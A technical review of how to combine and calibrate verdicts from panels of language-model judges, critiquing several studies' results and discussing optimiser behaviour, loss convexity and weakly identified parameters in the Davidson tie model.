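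Shared errors also make a panel overconfident. The nine judges in Kohli's test were each right about 68 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time, but the judges were right on 90.9 per cent of the 319 items on which they were unanimous.

Platt scaling corrects this with two fitted numbers:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*.

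With *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0, a probability of 99.99 per cent becomes 90.9 per cent. The shift *b* moves every prediction towards the same label. Temperature scaling leaves out *b*, so it can change a prediction's confidence but not which label is more probable.

Beta calibration has three fitted numbers. If *p* is the old probability,

new log-odds = *a* ln *p* + *b* ln(1 − *p*) + *c*.

The values 1, −1 and 0 leave *p* unchanged, and setting *b* = −*a* gives Platt scaling. When *a* and *b* vary separately, the correction can treat confident acceptances differently from confident rejections.

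Isotonic regression fits the labels as closely as possible with a step function that never decreases. Because it doesn't assume a formula, it is more flexible than the other methods and overfits more easily on a small calibration set.

All four methods work on a single number, the panel's combined score.

### Why another judge can't hurt in theory

Li's theoretical argument for keeping every judge is that an ideal aggregator can always ignore a useless vote. If the evaluator knows the exact probability of each label for every combination of votes, adding a judge can't increase the expected log loss or the expected squared error of the probabilities. Both fall if the new votes add information about the label, and otherwise they stay the same.

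The proof is sound and doesn't require independent judges. But it assumes the evaluator knows the probabilities, so it doesn't cover the case where they have to be estimated from 50 labels.

If 38 judges all guess at random, their correct weights are zero. With 50 labels, each estimated accuracy has a standard error of seven percentage points, so each estimated weight is off by about 0.28. On a new item, the 38 votes together add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.28 × √38 = 1.7. That is as large as the weight of a judge with 85 per cent accuracy, so the useless judges could often outvote a good one.

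Li acknowledges that the theorem describes an ideal case and relies on experiments to show that it holds with limited labels.

### Li's results after calibration

The experiments used four sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Li fitted the weights and the calibration on half of each set, measured log loss on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Li compared the whole panel with the five judges that were most accurate on the calibration half, using beta calibration for both.

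| Benchmark | Judges | Whole panel's accuracy before calibration | Log loss after: all judges | Log loss after: best five | Highest error rate possible with all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 73.9% | 0.016 | 0.019 | 2.3% |
| RewardBench | 104 | 93.6% | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 84.2% | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| LLMBar | 53 | not given | 0.012 | 0.014 | 1.7% |

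The last column follows from the definition of log loss. When a verdict is wrong, the true label had a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that item is at least ln 2 = 0.693. With an average loss of 0.016, at most 0.016/0.693 = 2.3 per cent of the verdicts can be wrong. Yet before calibration, the same panel was wrong on 26 per cent of JudgeBench.

A calibration map takes only the combined score as input, not the answers. It could remove nearly all the errors only if the panel strongly favoured one label but still ranked almost every item correctly. Majority vote's rise from 70.4 to 100 per cent accuracy on JudgeBench after beta calibration is even less plausible, because its score is just the share of judges that vote for each label.

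This is probably because nearly all the labels are the same. Li describes scoring a verdict as correct when it matches the right answer. If the data record each vote as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", the true label of every item is 1. A calibration map with a shift can then return a probability close to 1 for every item, whatever the votes, and always be right.

Isotonic regression provides the strongest evidence for this. Its loss is 0.001 on all four benchmarks, which is the lowest possible because Li restricts probabilities to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 (−ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001). Li attributes the result to overfitting, but overfitting should raise the loss on held-out items. Li also reports that the rank correlation between the scores before and after isotonic regression is undefined, which happens when all the outputs are equal. A constant prediction can reach a loss of 0.001 only if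 practically every label is the same.

Other results fit this explanation:

- Temperature scaling, which can't shift predictions towards one label, leaves accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 84.2 per cent. Platt scaling raises it to 98.8 per cent and beta calibration to 100 per cent.
- Platt scaling has a loss of 0.012 on JudgeBench in one table and 1.230 in another. A working fit couldn't do as badly as 1.230, because setting *a* and *b* to zero gives every item a probability of one half and a loss of 0.693. Common logistic-regression software refuses to fit data with only one label, and a program that then returned the scores unchanged would produce this figure.
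- Li replaced the true labels with random ones and got a loss of about 0.70 to 0.75, as expected for noise. But random labels include both values, so this check would give the same result whether or not the original labels were constant.

Li also concludes that about 30 labels are enough, because the loss of beta calibration drops sharply between 20 and 30. But at 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling have the same loss to three decimal places on all four benchmarks. The drop may therefore only reflect the program switching from temperature scaling to beta calibration at 30 labels.

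All this is an inference from the published tables, and the paper doesn't give the count of labels that would settle it. If the inference is right, the difference between 0.016 and 0.019 only measures how close each map came to a constant, and the calibrated results are no evidence for large panels.

The results without calibration don't have this problem, because the weighted vote treats the two labels symmetrically. In these results, a few selected judges did better than the full panel. On JudgeBench, the three most accurate judges were right 80.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent for all 38. On RewardBench, the best five reached 95.9 per cent and all 104 reached 93.6 per cent. The full panel's log loss on JudgeBench was 1.22, much worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50 per cent, so it badly needed calibration. We still don't know whether it would beat the best few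 judges after a valid calibration.

### Seven judges and 2,187 patterns

Zhu and colleagues avoided constant labels by including every pair of answers in both orders, so the better answer came first exactly half the time. On LLMBar, their best simple aggregators had a log loss of 0.557 and an accuracy of 71.9 per cent. Their judges differ from Li's, but this loss is much more believable than one of 0.012.

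The panel's seven judges are six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and the stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash. If each judge can vote for the first answer, the second or a tie, the panel can produce 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 patterns of votes. The most flexible aggregator is a table with a separate probability for every pattern. It can represent any relation between the votes and the labels. For example, it can learn that a rejection by judge C matters only when judge D accepts.

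The evaluator fills in the table by counting how often each pattern occurred with each label. Zhu and colleagues pull the resulting estimates slightly towards the overall share of positive labels. If half of all labels are positive and a pattern occurred twice, both times with a positive label, its estimate is (2 + 0.25)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.9. A pattern that never occurred in the calibration set gets the overall share as its estimate, so the judges' votes on that item are not used.

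Judges agree so often that most of the 2,187 possible patterns are rare, but together the rare patterns cover a sizeable share of replies. In a test on the safety of chatbot replies, the seven judges' votes were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 14 patterns. Even so, after 96 calibration labels, 21 per cent of new replies had a pattern that was absent from the table's calibration data, compared with none when the table used only one judge.

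The alternatives use far fewer parameters. They include the plain average of the votes, weights based on each judge's accuracy, and stacking, usually followed by isotonic regression. Some versions of stacking also weight each pair of judges.

Zhu and colleagues split the labels into three parts: one to order the judges, one to fit the aggregators, and one to choose an aggregator and decide how many judges to keep. They tested the result on a fourth set. The table gives the mean squared error with the fewest and the most labels used for fitting, averaged over 30 random splits. Arena100K consists of votes from Chatbot Arena.

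| Benchmark | Labels for fitting | Pattern table | Simple aggregator | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.0252 | 0.0219 | 0.0013 to 0.0053 |
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.0240 | 0.0227 | −0.0001 to 0.0028 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.2254 | 0.2212 | −0.0036 to 0.0120 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.2039 | 0.1826 | 0.0186 to 0.0241 |
| SummEval | 32 | 0.0569 | 0.0511 | 0.0032 to 0.0084 |
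| SummEval | 800 | 0.0444 | 0.0435 | −0.0001 to 0.0019 |
| Arena100K | 50 | 0.2383 | 0.2372 | −0.0033 to 0.0056 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.2311 | 0.2321 | −0.0045 to 0.0026 |

The simple aggregators had the lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and label count. The interval for the difference excluded zero in 11 of the 20, always in their favour. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 30 divisions reuse the same items. Many of the differences are also tiny, and the choice of aggregator would matter much in practice only on LLMBar.

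On LLMBar, the simple aggregators' lead grew from 0.004 with 20 labels to 0.021 with 300, although extra labels should help the pattern table most. One likely reason is that the simple aggregators could use more of the panel. With 300 labels, they used all seven judges, while the pattern table used four on average.

This bears directly on Li's question. At the largest label counts, Zhu and colleagues compared keeping all seven judges with letting the validation labels decide how many to keep:

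| Benchmark | Pattern table: all seven | Pattern table: number chosen | Simple: all seven | Simple: number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.0277 | 0.0251 | 0.0218 | 0.0225 |
| LLMBar | 0.2110 | 0.2031 | 0.1857 | 0.1857 |
| SummEval | 0.0588 | 0.0454 | 0.0433 | 0.0435 |
| Arena100K | 0.2448 | 0.2331 | 0.2316 | 0.2324 |

Keeping every judge did no harm with a simple aggregator, but with the pattern table it increased the error on all four benchmarks. This gives Li's advice some support for a panel of seven with a simple aggregator and several hundred labels, but it doesn't justify a panel of 174.

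The choice of weights mattered only on LLMBar, which includes answers designed to fool judges. There, the plain average of the seven votes had an error of 0.245 after isotonic regression, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving every item a probability of one half. Weighting each judge by its accuracy lowered the error to 0.195, and logistic regression lowered it to 0.181. On RewardBench, the plain average had an error of 0.022 and logistic regression had 0.021.

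Choosing among aggregators also uses up labels. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues had only 64 labels in total. Using accuracy weights throughout gave an error of 0.025 on RewardBench and 0.205 on LLMBar, while choosing from all the aggregators by cross-validation gave 0.032 and 0.214. An evaluator with so few labels does better to choose a simple aggregator in advance.

### When the combination of votes matters

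A weighted sum can fail completely when the meaning of one vote depends on the others. In an extreme case that Zhu and colleagues built with artificial data, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of six judges vote positive. Changing any one vote reverses the label, so no judge's vote is informative on its own.

As the number of labels rose from 16 to 512, the pattern table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061, and the share of new items with an unseen pattern fell from 77 per cent to zero. The table's lead over the best simple aggregator fell from 0.123 at 256 labels to 0.010 at 2,048. That decline is puzzling, because a weighted sum can't learn a pure odd-or-even rule however many labels it is fitted to. The artificial data probably also contained simpler clues.

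Real judges are unlikely to combine in this way. More realistically, an answer might be good only if two judges both accept it, for example because one checks facts and the other checks whether the answer follows instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of such a rule, the pattern table (0.139) and stacking (0.137) were nearly equal with 50 labels. With 3,000 labels, the table was ahead, at 0.107 compared with 0.115 for stacking.

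Their real data showed little sign of even this much interaction. At the largest label counts, weights for pairs of judges did no better than a separate weight for each judge on any of the four benchmarks. But all seven judges assessed overall quality or the same criterion, so a panel in which each judge checks something different might give a different result.

### Weights that change from item to item

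A judge may deserve more weight on some items than on others. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to set the judges' weights separately for each item. The network's inputs are each judge's probabilities for the possible scores and summaries such as the judge's confidence. The aggregator then combines the judges' probabilities by a weighted geometric mean, sharpens the result slightly and takes the expected score.

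The geometric mean favors scores that the judges agree on, but it also lets any one judge nearly rule out a score by giving it a very low probability. If two equally weighted judges assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.01 to a score of 4, the ordinary mean is 0.405, while the geometric mean is 0.089 before the probabilities of all the scores are rescaled to add up to 1.

The panel has six small open models. The main test covered ten conditions, each a dataset paired with a rating scale, and measured the rank correlation with human scores:

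| Method | Average correlation | JudgeMoE's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.304 | 0.079 (0.039 to 0.119) |
| Fixed weights that allow for correlated errors | 0.341 | 0.043 (−0.001 to 0.085) |
| Best single judge in each condition | 0.341 | 0.042 (−0.007 to 0.088) |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 | |

JudgeMoE clearly beats equal weights, but the comparison with fixed weights tests whether varying the weights helps, and the interval for that difference includes zero. With six more conditions, that lead shrank to 0.025, and JudgeMoE won in nine of the 16 conditions. Its lead over the best single judge was 0.039 and statistically significant, although several conditions share the same data, so they aren't 16 independent tests.

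The method also needs far more labels than most evaluators have. The collection of human-scored answers contains 212,953 training examples, and even with that many, the network sometimes failed. On translations rated from 1 to 5, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.04, while the best single judge reached 0.14. Retraining the network with only two of the judges raised its correlation to 0.16.

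Another translation test shows how far a fitted aggregator can fall short of the ideal one in Li's theorem. Liu, James and colleagues added COMET, a specialised translation metric, to a panel of three language models. COMET alone had a correlation of 0.433, which an ideal aggregator could have matched by ignoring the language models. But adding COMET lowered JudgeMoE's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162, while equal weights reached 0.393.

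### How much another judge can add

Shared errors limit every aggregator that averages its judges. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the average of *m* judges has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*].

Adding judges to the panel shrinks only the second term. In the main JudgeMoE test, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.78. Averaging six such judges removes 18 per cent of the error variance, and averaging an unlimited number would remove only 22 per cent.

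The correlation was lower among Kohli's nine models, at 0.391, but adding models still helped little. Subsets of five were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and all nine were equivalent to 2.2. A panel of models with this correlation could not exceed 1/0.391 = 2.6 independent votes, however many it included.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a similar result with 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model.

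Unlike Kohli's panel, this one was more accurate than any of its members. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the number of effective votes whether a panel is worthwhile, and has to compare the panel with the best single judge on labelled items.

The quality of the new judge matters too. When Zhu and colleagues added DeepSeek V4 Flash to their six smaller models, the pattern table's error on LLMBar fell from 0.226 to 0.204. Replacing the pattern table with a simple aggregator reduced the error on LLMBar by about the same amount.

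## Whether the optimiser matters: restarts, bounds and flat directions

Fitting an aggregator means finding the parameter values with the lowest loss on the calibration set. The optimiser, the program that searches for these values, can stop too early or return values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Dadkhahi et al. and Jain et al. guard against this by running L-BFGS-B from several starting points. Such restarts help only with some losses, and they can't identify the value of a parameter that the labels leave undetermined.

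### How L-BFGS-B takes a step

Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, describe a method that repeats five steps:

1. Calculate the loss and its gradient at the current point. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases.
2. Estimate the curvature, which is how fast the slopes themselves change, from the last few steps. If raising β from 1 to 1.5 changed its slope from −0.30 to −0.10, the slope rises by 0.4 per unit of β. It should therefore reach zero after another 0.10/0.4 = 0.25, at β = 1.75.
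3. Build a simple bowl-shaped approximation of the loss from these slopes and curvatures, and move downhill on it. Hold any parameter that reaches its bound fixed there, and look for the bottom of the bowl using the others.
4. Try a full step towards that point. If the real loss doesn't fall enough, shorten the step and try again. This is the line search.
5. Store the step and the change in the gradient, discard the oldest stored pair if the memory is full, and start again.

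L-BFGS-B is a quasi-Newton method, which means it estimates the curvature that Newton's method calculates exactly from second derivatives. The L stands for limited memory and the final B for bounds.

The method stops when all the slopes are close to zero, ignoring any that would take a parameter past its bound. The version in SciPy, a widely used Python library, also stops when an iteration barely lowers the loss. In release 1.4.1, the default thresholds for SciPy's *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')* were 0.00001 for the slopes and about two billionths for the fall in the loss.

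Byrd and colleagues designed the method for problems with many variables and tested it on problems with 44 to 2,000. They expected it to be less competitive where exact second derivatives are available. The Davidson model has only three parameters, so it has just six distinct second derivatives, which a program can easily calculate exactly. For such a small model, the method's limited memory brings no benefit, and its handling of bounds is the only special feature that matters.

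Other optimisers can still do worse. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) first fitted small curves by squared error with Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train neural networks. The results were noisy and some of the fits were clearly poor, so the paper switched to L-BFGS, the version without bounds. Platt scaling has only two parameters, yet Lin, Lin and Weng (2007) published an algorithm for it that provably converges and avoids numerical difficulties, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. An evaluator is safer with a tested library than with a home-made optimiser.

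### What ten starts can repair

An optimiser that only moves downhill ends at the local minimum its starting point leads to. If the loss has several local minima, a run from another starting point may find a lower one. If a random start has a 30 per cent chance of leading to the lowest minimum, five independent starts would all miss it 17 per cent of the time, and ten would all miss it only 3 per cent of the time.

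This calculation requires starting points that are spread out. Dadkhahi and colleagues mention only a "few random restarts", without giving the number or the range of starting points. Jain and colleagues ran the optimiser ten times for each calibration set and kept the run with the lowest training loss. Each model's share of valid feedback started at its average approval rate, and every judge's sensitivity and specificity started at 1, with small random offsets.

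These ten starts are all close together and describe nearly perfect judges, although most of the real specificities were below 0.25. Such runs can show whether a small change in the starting point affects the result, but they could easily all miss a better solution further away. The paper is also inconsistent about the optimiser. The main text gives L-BFGS-B, with every rate kept between 0 and 1, but an appendix gives BFGS, which has no built-in bounds.

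Without human labels, the regression has a more serious problem that no restart can repair. Its predicted approval rate can be written as

sensitivity − (share of invalid feedback) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The predictions stay the same if every model's share of invalid feedback halves and every judge's value of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) doubles. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 approves 93.9 per cent of the feedback from a model whose feedback is 10 per cent invalid. A judge with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.46 would approve the same percentage if only 5 per cent were invalid. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge with the highest specificity, the change requires a specificity of only 0.91, which is within the bounds.

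The loss is therefore flat along a direction in which the models' estimated quality changes but the fit doesn't, so choosing the run with the lowest training loss can't identify the right estimate. The regression starts from the plain average of the judges' approval rates, which Jain and colleagues call a surprisingly strong baseline. Without labels, lowering the loss made the estimates worse than that average, with an error of 15.8 points, the highest of any method in the comparison.

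Labels remove this ambiguity because they tie the judges' error rates to known values. Once those rates are fixed, the loss for a new model depends only on its share of valid feedback and has a single minimum. The ten runs may still have helped, because the penalties in the loss are square roots of average squared differences and so have a sharp corner where the estimated rates equal the known ones. L-BFGS-B relies on slopes that change smoothly and can stop early near such a corner. Removing the square roots would fix this more directly than restarting. Jain and colleagues plot the variation between runs together with the variation between calibration sets, so the effect of the restarts can't be seen separately.

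### Log loss has a single valley

Whether fitting the Davidson model requires restarts depends on the loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global one.

The log loss of the Davidson model is convex. Its three labels have the scores *u* = β*s*, η = η<sub>0</sub> + γ*t* and −*u*, and the log loss of one item is

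ln(e<sup>*u*</sup> + e<sup>η</sup> + e<sup>−*u*</sup>) − (score of the true label).

The first term is convex in the scores and the second is linear. The features *s* and *t* are fixed for each item, so the scores are linear in β, η<sub>0</sub> and γ. A convex function of linear functions is convex, so each item's loss is convex in the parameters, and so is the sum over items.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses the same argument for temperature scaling, which has one parameter, and fits it by bisection instead of a quasi-Newton method. The search starts with the parameter's logarithm between −16 and 16 and halves the interval 30 times, which leaves a width of about 0.00000003. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), which also proves that this loss is convex, notes that the original implementation used L-BFGS but describes simpler methods as equally suitable.

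With a convex loss, a bad result usually comes from the data rather than the optimiser. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted Platt scaling to the probabilities that eight small open models gave for an answer being correct. They used L-BFGS-B on log loss, with the slope *a* restricted to between 0 and 50, and mention no restarts. Each fit used 24 labelled answers. In 13 of the 64 fits (20.3 per cent), the slope fell below 0.01, so the corrected judge gave practically the same probability to every answer. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to tasks in which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. Restarting from another point would have produced the same slope.

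### Plateaus and false minima under DRPS

Dadkhahi and colleagues call the DRPS landscape superior to that of MAE, which jumps whenever a verdict changes. DRPS is smooth but not convex.

The simplest example has one label and one variable, *z*. Let the true label have probability sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), so the squared loss is (1 − sigmoid(*z*))². When a tie is impossible, the DRPS of an item is twice this loss.

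| *z* | Probability of the true label | Squared loss | Its slope | Log loss | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.995 | −0.005 | 6.00 | −0.998 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.907 | −0.086 | 3.05 | −0.953 |
| −0.69 | 0.333 | 0.444 | −0.296 | 1.10 | −0.667 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.69 | −0.500 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.002 | −0.004 | 0.05 | −0.047 |

Log loss is steepest where the prediction is worst, whereas squared loss is steepest at a predicted probability of one third and flattens on both sides. At *z* = −6 the prediction is almost completely wrong, but the slope of the squared loss is only 0.005, about the same as at *z* = 3, where the prediction is already good.

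A single item creates only a plateau in the squared loss, but several items that are best fitted by different parameter values can create a false minimum. Suppose three items have log-odds of *z* and the label 1, and two others have log-odds of *z* + 4 and the label 0, so the model ranks them the wrong way round. The total squared loss is 3.00 at *z* = −8, 3.88 at *z* = −2 and 2.00 at *z* = 4. An optimiser that starts to the left of this hump fits the two items labelled 0 but not the three labelled 1, while one that starts to the right does the opposite and reaches the lower loss. Log loss has only one minimum here, at about *z* = −0.6, and an optimiser reaches it from either side.

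In the Davidson model, plateaus can also make the optimiser miss ties. For an item labelled as a tie, the slope of DRPS with respect to η is

−2*p*<sub>0</sub>(*p*<sub>+</sub>² + *p*<sub>−</sub>²),

which vanishes as the predicted probability of a tie, *p*<sub>0</sub>, approaches zero. The slope of log loss is −(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>), which approaches −1. Dadkhahi and colleagues allow γ to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. A random start at γ = 8 and η<sub>0</sub> = 0 gives an item with 12 votes and no tie votes a tie probability of about one in a billion. If most items look like this, the slopes for η<sub>0</sub> and γ may be below the stopping threshold from the beginning. The run could then end with hardly any predicted ties even if half of the labels are ties.

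Some theoretical results are reassuring. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) proves that, for squared loss with a sigmoid, all local minima are global under certain conditions, including that the features are bounded and vary in every direction. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016) shows that with enough data, the minima on a sample correspond one to one to those in the whole population. *On the alpha-loss Landscape in the Logistic Model* (2020) studies a family of losses that includes log loss. Under mild assumptions, the loss stays strongly convex when moving away from log loss in one direction, but this is not guaranteed in the other. But 50 labelled items with few tie votes may not meet the conditions of any of these results. In the five-item example, the labels contradict the model's ranking, which can happen by chance in a small sample.

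Restarts are therefore reasonable when the loss is DRPS. Fitting takes much less time than collecting the votes, so an evaluator can run dozens. One start should be the minimum of log loss, which is easy to find and avoids the plateaus. Dadkhahi and colleagues don't report whether their runs ever ended at different losses, so there is no evidence that the restarts improved their aggregator.

### Why the tie parameter hits its ceiling

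The fitted values show a different problem. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted the model to 20 random calibration sets for each task, with β between 0.001 and 5, e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> between 0.0001 and 1,000, and γ between −10 and 10. Each cell below gives the mean, then the range of the middle half of the fits. The last column, calculated from the means, gives the weight e<sup>η</sup> of a tie when none of 12 votes is a tie.

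| Task | β | γ | e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> | Tie weight, no tie votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.62 (0.41–0.85) | 0.50 (0.23–0.73) | 1.40 (0.70–1.27) | 0.39 |
| Chinese–English | 0.87 (0.73–0.95) | 0.56 (0.22–0.54) | 0.47 (0.37–0.64) | 0.11 |
| Precise IF | 1.19 (0.83–1.33) | 0.52 (0.26–0.62) | 14.3 (4.0–9.2) | 3.8 |
| Factuality | 1.07 (0.72–1.11) | 1.22 (0.40–2.20) | 412.7 (8.7–1,000) | 18 |
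| Math | 2.07 (1.05–3.12) | 1.63 (1.29–2.23) | 653.6 (317–1,000) | 10 |
| Focus | 1.74 (1.05–2.21) | 1.82 (1.34–2.44) | 766.2 (778–1,000) | 7.2 |
| Safety | 1.41 (0.92–1.39) | 1.94 (1.37–2.51) | 686.7 (217–1,000) | 4.7 |
| Ties | 2.85 (1.48–3.87) | 2.20 (1.19–2.59) | 960.5 (1,000–1,000) | 3.4 |

On Ties, at least about three-quarters of the fits stopped at the upper bound of 1,000. On four other tasks, at least about a quarter did.

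The cause is the tie feature. If an item has no tie votes, *t* equals −ln(*n* + 1), which is −2.565 for 12 votes, so its tie score is η<sub>0</sub> − 2.565γ. When a judge rarely votes for a tie, most items have this same score. The labels then determine η<sub>0</sub> − 2.565γ fairly well, but they provide little information about η<sub>0</sub> and γ separately. Statisticians call such parameters weakly identified. For example, increasing γ by 1 and multiplying e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> by 13 has no effect on any item without tie votes.

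The table shows three such combinations, all with the average β for Math. The last four columns give the probability of a tie for different tallies.

| γ | e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> | 12–0–0 | 11–0–1 | 7–1–4 | 3–6–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.63 | 654 | 0.411 | 0.604 | 0.932 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 130 | 0.411 | 0.604 | 0.899 | 0.972 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.411 | 0.604 | 0.817 | 0.833 |

The first two rows give the same verdict for all 91 possible tallies, although e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> is five times as large in the first. The third row differs on only six tallies, such as 11–1–0. Only items with tie votes can show which row is right, and a calibration set of 50 may contain few of them. Starting from the third row, γ only has to rise to 1.8 for e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> to reach 1,000, so a handful of items can move the fit to the bound.

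This makes the parameters hard to interpret. Across the six RewardBench 2 sets, e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> varies by a factor of 67, but the tie weight for an item without tie votes varies by a factor of only about five. Dadkhahi and colleagues sort the tasks by e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> and γ, and conclude from the low values on Precise IF that the judge needs little correction there. But this tie weight is 3.8 on Precise IF, between the values for Ties and Safety, which they class as needing strong correction. With the average values for Precise IF, only a unanimous vote of 12 produces a winner, which is a strong correction.

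Averaging the fitted parameters can also mislead. With the average values for Factuality, the formula would never return a winner, even after a unanimous vote, but the aggregators fitted to that task returned one in about 288 of 937 test pairs. The mean of e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> is far above a typical value because a few fits are at the bound of 1,000. In their text, Dadkhahi and colleagues give e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> for Factuality as about 33 instead of 412.7. With 33, the formula returns a winner when the votes are 10 to 2 or more lopsided, which is much closer to what the aggregators did.

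Some of the variation may be numerical. The bounds are stated for e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup>, so the program may have varied this number directly instead of η<sub>0</sub>. The slope with respect to e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> is the slope with respect to η<sub>0</sub> divided by e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup>. When e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> is 650, a slope of 0.005 in η<sub>0</sub> becomes 0.0000077. This is below SciPy's default threshold, so the optimiser could stop too early. Varying η<sub>0</sub> itself avoids the problem.

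Because the tie feature depends on *n*, changing the number of votes also requires a new fit. Going from 12 votes to four lowers ln(*n* + 1) from 2.565 to 1.609, so the tie score of an item without tie votes rises by about 0.96γ. This multiplies the weight of a tie by 4.7 (from 10 to 47) with the average γ for Math, but by only 1.7 with the average γ for Chinese to English. The size of the shift therefore depends on γ, which the labels barely determine.

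Replacing *t* with ln(*c*<sub>0</sub> + 1) makes the fit easier to interpret. The new feature is zero for items without tie votes, so η<sub>0</sub> becomes the tie score of such an item, which the labels determine well. For a fixed number of votes, the model can still make exactly the same predictions. For the average Math values, e<sup>η<sub>0</sub></sup> falls from 654 to 10, far from the bound. γ remains uncertain, but its uncertainty no longer spreads to η<sub>0</sub>.

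### When the calibration labels fit too well

A convex loss can have no minimum. Suppose every unanimous vote in the calibration set goes to the answer that humans preferred, and every divided vote belongs to a pair labelled as a tie. The model can then separate the labels perfectly. As its parameters grow, the probability it gives each human label approaches 1 and the loss keeps falling, so the optimiser continues until it reaches a bound or meets its stopping rule.

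*The Well-Tempered Classifier* describes the same behaviour in temperature scaling. If every calibration item is classified correctly, the best fit makes the model completely certain. According to the paper, the more realistic explanation is that the calibration set is too small, in which case the fit makes the model overconfident.

Missing labels have a similar effect. If 18 per cent of pairs are ties, as in the Chinese-to-English set, a random sample of 20 pairs contains no ties about 2 per cent of the time. Without ties in the sample, the loss keeps falling however far η<sub>0</sub> decreases.

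Bounds stop the parameters of such a fit from diverging, but the result then depends on where the evaluator set the bounds. Many of the fits in the table would probably have had different parameters if the upper bound had been 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Regularisation is a less arbitrary solution. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving parameters away from sensible defaults, such as β = 1. With a squared penalty on every parameter, log loss stays convex and has exactly one minimum, even if the labels are perfectly separated or leave the loss flat in some direction. The less informative the labels are, the more the penalty determines the result.

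With the original feature *t*, pulling both η<sub>0</sub> and γ towards defaults of zero can cause a tie vote to make a predicted tie less likely. For example, if no calibration item had any tie votes and fitting the labels required a tie weight of 10, equal penalties would give γ = −0.78. With ln(*c*<sub>0</sub> + 1) as the feature, the same penalty would give γ = 0, so tie votes would have no effect until the labels showed that they should.

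*Rethinking Early Stopping* smooths the probabilities after the fit instead. It averages the fitted probabilities with equal probabilities for all labels, using weights of *N*/(*N* + 1) and 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of calibration items. With 50 items and three labels, every probability then lies between 0.0065 and 0.987, which limits the log loss of a single confident mistake to about 5. The smoothing doesn't determine γ, so it can't replace regularisation where tie votes are rare.

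### Checking a fit

Four checks, which use only the calibration set, can show whether the optimiser failed or the labels contain too little information.

1. **Compare losses and verdicts across starts.** Run the optimiser from points that are far apart, and list the final loss and the verdict for each of the 91 tallies. If some runs have a higher loss, they failed, and the run with the lowest loss is the one to keep. If the losses and verdicts agree but the parameters differ, the fit has a flat direction that doesn't matter for the current number of votes. If the losses are practically equal but the verdicts differ, the labels don't determine those verdicts, and more starts won't help.

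2. **Search a grid.** With 40 values for each of three parameters, there are 64,000 combinations. On 50 items, this requires 3.2 million simple calculations, which take a computer a few seconds at most. If the best grid point has a clearly lower loss than the optimiser's result, the optimiser missed the minimum. A grid can also minimise MAE directly because it doesn't need slopes. But MAE on 50 items can change only in steps of 0.02, so many combinations will share the lowest value, and DRPS or log loss is still useful for choosing between them.

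3. **Report every bound that the fit reaches.** Then widen the bound and fit again. If the verdicts stay the same, the bound is harmless. If they change, the evaluator's choice of bound is doing part of the work that the labels should do, and regularisation is preferable.

4. **Refit on resampled items.** Draw 50 items at random from the 50 in the calibration set, allowing repeats, fit the aggregator to them, and do this a few hundred times. The variation in the verdicts shows how much they depend on which items happened to be labelled. Suppose that changing the start alters the verdict on two of 1,000 pairs and resampling alters it on 80. A better optimiser could then improve very little, and the evaluator should spend the effort on labels.

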